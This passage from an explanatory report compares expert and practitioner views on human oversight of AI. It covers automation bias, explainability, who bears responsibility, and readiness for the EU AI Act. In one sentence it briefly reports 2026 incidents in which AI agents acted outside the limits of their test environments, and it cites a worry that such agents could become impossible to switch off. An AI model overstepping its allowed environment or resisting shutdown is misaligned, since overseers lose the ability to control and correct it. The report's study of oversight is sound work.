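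Some experts did treat human oversight as a safeguard against other risks. One listed it with bias audits and more diverse training data as a way to reduce discrimination, and lowered their estimate of the chance of severe harm from 30% to 20% with such measures in place. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, experts had proposed controls that kept people in command but considered them insufficient, according to an AI-generated summary of earlier comments that the researchers gave participants.

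This reply has a weakness, because the list already included some causes of harm, and experts rated them highly. Competitive dynamics, meaning the pressure to release AI before it is safe, tied for the highest severity score. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from governance failure, which covers inadequate regulation, at about 14% if nobody added safeguards. So they were willing to rate a cause as highly as a direct harm. But the list had no category for reviewers who miss errors or lack the authority to correct them, so experts could not rate that problem.

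The study therefore weakens the claim that overreliance by itself is among the most serious risks of AI. It doesn't test whether oversight failures contribute to many of the other risks. Testing this would require estimates of how much discrimination, fraud or misaligned behaviour better oversight could prevent, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well any safeguard works.

The ratings may also be out of date. Experts gave their last answers in November 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits of their test environments. One expert had already worried that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to turn them off.

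### Do organisations have too little oversight?

For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for an hour each. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, three in data analytics, and the rest in areas such as marketing, product design and customer support. Their employers ranged from a firm with fewer than 50 staff to one with more than 100,000, and all already used AI in core parts of the business.

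The interviews covered trustworthy AI in general, including data quality, security and energy use. On oversight, these were the main complaints and requests:

| What the practitioners said | How many of the 15 |
|---|---|
| People must be able to understand a model's decisions | 13 |
| Companies risk automating too much | 10 |
| AI systems have too few humans in the loop | 8 |
| People should check the system at certain points | 8 |
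| AI needs ongoing monitoring | 6 |
| The professionals involved lack education or training | 4 |
| Human reviewers could introduce bias | 2 |

McCormack and colleagues list who raised each point, which shows how far the complaints overlap. Thirteen people said that there were too few humans in the loop or that companies risked automating too much, and five of them said both. That is strong agreement for a small group, especially as the interviews weren't mainly about oversight.

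Just as many, 13 of the 15, said companies were rushing to use AI without properly considering the risks, and one said their employer hadn't taught staff about those risks. The Delphi experts showed a similar concern when they gave competitive dynamics a high rating, although they were rating competition between AI developers or states rather than between the companies that buy AI. On this evidence, the two groups may agree more about the pressure to move fast than about oversight.

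Several practitioners wanted mandatory "gates" where a person makes the decision. One compared this to aviation, where pilots must take over at certain thresholds, and thought every AI system should work the same way. This model is demanding to copy because pilots practise taking over, while a recruiter who has spent a year approving a CV tool's shortlists may not have.

Another practitioner suggested that companies halve the number of jobs in a department instead of eliminating it, and have the remaining staff use AI with enough human checks. Whether staff have enough time for those checks depends on their workload. If a company has ten recruiters who each read 600 applications a month and it keeps only five recruiters, each will have 1,200 applications to read. They will have half as long for each one unless the AI saves them time elsewhere, and the company may want to use any time saved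 to process more applications.

The practitioners' complaint is also mostly about how many people are involved. A company could satisfy the eight who wanted more humans in the loop by hiring reviewers who approve the results without checking them.

### Do they expect human review to work?

The practitioners said much less about oversight failing than about oversight being absent. Two thought human reviewers could introduce bias and two others mentioned overreliance on AI, compared with 13 who complained of too much automation or too few people. One practitioner described a conflict of interest in which an overseer who owns shares in the company can't choose impartially between profit and ethics. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that overseer lacks fitting intentions.

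After the interviews, McCormack and colleagues reviewed research on each of the main themes. On oversight, they found that researchers and practitioners both worried about over-automation and loss of human control. Both groups also wanted overseers to have proper training, which the practitioners said was often missing. But researchers focused more than practitioners did on whether overseers could do the job. They discussed automation bias, and reviewers who unfairly reject a system's output and add their own bias. They also stressed overseers' working conditions, and whether the organisation had chosen the right person, process and moment for a check.

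This comparison probably overstates the agreement. The researchers chose which literature to review based on the interview findings, so they were likely to find work on the same concerns. The differences are more informative, because the researchers weren't looking for them. Automation bias is one of the best-known problems in research on oversight, yet hardly any practitioners mentioned anything like it.

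Practitioners' experience may explain this. They can easily see when nobody checks a system, but a reviewer who misses an error usually doesn't know it. Researchers can count these misses by planting errors.

Some experts in the Delphi study said the problem gets worse with use. One wrote that generative AI is "nearly accurate", so people gradually stop being suspicious and then miss its really big mistakes. Another pointed to lawyers who had submitted court documents containing material that an AI had made up. Those lawyers were responsible for checking the text, so humans were involved in these cases and still failed to prevent the errors.

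Not everyone in business shares the practitioners' emphasis on numbers. The consultancy BCG warns that "simply telling people to watch over the AI isn't a solution". It describes reviewers who check whether an answer is accurate but don't know which questions the system is supposed to answer. If an employee asked the supermarket's recruiting chatbot for legal advice on a dismissal, such a reviewer might approve a correct answer that the chatbot should never have given. BCG sells advice on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in making oversight sound difficult, but a diligent reviewer could plausibly fail in this way.

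### Would understanding the system solve the problem?

Practitioners and experts agree most closely that overseers need to understand the system. Of the 15 practitioners McCormack and colleagues interviewed, 13 said this understanding was necessary. One added that proper oversight is possible only if people understand what goes in, what comes out and the steps in between.

In 2025, the magazine MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked 30 specialists in AI strategy whether they agreed with a related statement: "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." Explainability means giving people clear and meaningful reasons for a system's decision. About 23 of the 30 (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability*.

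Many argued that oversight depends on explanations. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank said that without them, a human reviewer becomes "a rubber stamp". Richard Benjamins of the company RAIght.ai argued that if a system makes mistakes, doctors shouldn't accept its diagnosis without understanding the reason for it. Others thought explanations were valuable apart from oversight, because they help developers find faults and let people challenge decisions that affect them.

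Not everyone agreed on how much explanation is possible. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because modern systems have become about as complex as the human brain. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute accepted that explanations are sometimes impossible, and thought strong oversight and subject expertise were critical in those cases. Overseers can do some useful work without an explanation. For example, a safety officer who doesn't understand how a scan program works can still count how often it misses bleeds.

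The experimental evidence for explanations is weaker than the agreement between experts and practitioners suggests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. A doctor who follows Benjamins' advice and asks for the reason behind a diagnosis may even get a persuasive reason for a wrong one.

People overseeing a tool still need to understand it. A recruiter who doesn't know what a score of 72 measures can't judge whether it is too low. But knowing how a tool was built and where it tends to fail is different from reading its explanation for one applicant's score. The practitioners seem to have meant both kinds of understanding, while most of the experiments tested only explanations for individual outputs. Broader training might still help where those explanations haven't.

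The panel's answer also provides little evidence about whether oversight works, because the statement was premised on oversight being effective. A panelist could disagree with it whether they thought reviewers catch every error or none.

MIT Sloan Management Review recommends comparing how often people reject a system's output at work with how often they rejected it in testing. If recruiters rejected 8% of the CV tool's results in testing but reject only 1% in their daily work, they may have stopped paying attention, or the test results may have contained more errors.

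The magazine and BCG also surveyed executives that spring and received 1,221 responses about how far organisations were addressing responsible AI. The article's findings on oversight come from the panel, so they don't show what those executives think.

### Who should provide it?

Experts and practitioners answered this question differently, partly because they were thinking of different problems. In the Delphi study, experts rated how responsible seven kinds of organisation or person were for addressing each risk. For the CV tool, the firm that built its language model would be a general-purpose developer, the software company a specialised developer, the supermarket chain a deployer, the recruiter a user, and the applicants affected stakeholders.

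The experts held developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks, and gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and affected people were the most vulnerable to most risks, but the experts gave them moderate responsibility at most. One expert explained that holding affected people responsible would misplace accountability, since they lack the power and influence to reduce the risk.

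The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight differently, giving most of it to the software company and the employer rather than the language model's developer. The experts weren't necessarily objecting to this, because their ratings covered risks such as weapons, which a recruiter can do little about. On overreliance, one expert argued that deployers would be responsible if they ignored effective safeguards, which they often have commercial reasons to do.

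Opinions on loss of human agency varied more. One expert held the user primarily responsible and wanted people to learn to delegate more carefully. Another raised the developers' rating because their design choices determine how much control people keep.

Practitioners were more concerned with responsibilities inside their own companies. Ten of the 15 in McCormack and colleagues' study wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Three mentioned AI councils or steering committees, which some companies had set up only after they began using AI. Two wanted the law to require an oversight role, and one asked why the AI Act had no equivalent of the data protection officer that the GDPR requires in some organisations. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to competent people, but a data protection officer also has a protected position and reports to the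 highest level of management. An AI officer with similar standing might have had more success than Colleen Taylor did when she warned about Robodebt.

Three practitioners said the provider or developer was seen as accountable for an AI system. One expected their organisation's tools to stop them from breaking the rules, though the tools didn't always do so. These views resemble the Delphi experts' preference for solving problems before a system reaches its users. They could also lead employers to neglect their own duties, like the companies that told IAPP's consultant that compliance was "the vendor's job".

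Both groups were wary of relying on companies' good intentions. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer who slows down for safety bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit, so voluntary action won't be enough. Six practitioners described a conflict between fairness and profit. Seven thought fines or orders to stop an activity were at least somewhat helpful, but five of them also worried that fines were too low or not effective enough.

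### Are companies ready for the AI Act?

The practitioners gave their interviews before the EU postponed the Act's oversight duties, and many didn't feel ready. Five were confused about how the Act would affect them. Eleven said AI lacked its own standards for trustworthiness, and eight said there weren't enough tools for assessing it.

A company that buys AI also depends on what its supplier says. Ten of the 15 said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance. One said they couldn't assure clients that their AI product was secure, because they had no way to verify its supplier's security. The supermarket chain would have the same problem with oversight. If the software company claims that recruiters catch 90% of the CV tool's errors, the chain has little reason to believe it unless the company publishes a test or the chain runs its own.

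Some practitioners didn't trust audits to solve this. Two said auditors faced financial pressure to approve a company's compliance. Three thought existing ISO standards were no longer sufficient and wanted technology that assesses AI systems in real time. One criticised ISO 27001, an information security standard, because it examines an organisation at a single point in time while AI systems keep changing.

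Not all practitioners expected the work to be endless. One recalled that the GDPR had been a big project at first, but that monitoring and training were enough once the new procedures were in place. Human oversight may be harder to maintain this way, because reviewers can become less attentive even when the procedures stay the same. Another practitioner pointed out that smaller companies may also struggle, since they can now buy powerful AI without having the staff to oversee it.

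### How far can the groups be compared?

The studies asked about different things, and a result from one can't be set directly against a result from another.

| Study | Who answered | What they were asked | Main limit for questions about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI risk | How severe and concerning 24 risks are, and who is responsible | No category for oversight that fails |
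| McCormack and colleagues | 15 professionals who work with AI | Open discussion of trustworthy AI | Counts who raised a point, not who agreed with it |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | 30 specialists in AI strategy | Whether effective oversight reduces the need for explanations | Assumes that oversight is effective |

The wording of the questions probably makes the practitioners look more worried by comparison. They could mention as many problems as they liked, while the experts could choose only three top concerns from a list of 24 risks that included weapons and mass manipulation. An expert could consider weak oversight a serious problem and still leave it out. If the researchers had asked the 15 practitioners to choose three from the same list, many might also have left it out.

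Interviews can also miss concerns that people hold but don't mention. Only two practitioners said that reviewers might add bias, but most of the other 13 might have accepted that people are biased too if someone had asked them directly.

Fifteen people are also too few to estimate how common a view is. Eight of 15 is 53%, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share among similar professionals could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the sample wasn't random. It included no machine learning engineers, who might have more confidence in automation or know more about its faults. All the participants worked in Ireland or the UK, close to the debate over the AI Act.

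The Delphi panel was much larger but also partly self-selected. Of 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do. The practitioners who gave up an hour to discuss trustworthy AI may also have been unusually concerned. Both studies could overstate how worried their group is, but nobody can tell by how much, or whether the errors would cancel out in a comparison.

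The two groups also overlap. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, the panel included people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. Of the 227 participants whose type of employer is known, 39 worked for companies, nine of them at frontier AI developers. The management panel was even more mixed, with members from a fashion retailer, an energy company and several banks. Some of the "experts" in these studies therefore buy or manage AI at work, and their answers may reflect the same experience as the practitioners'.
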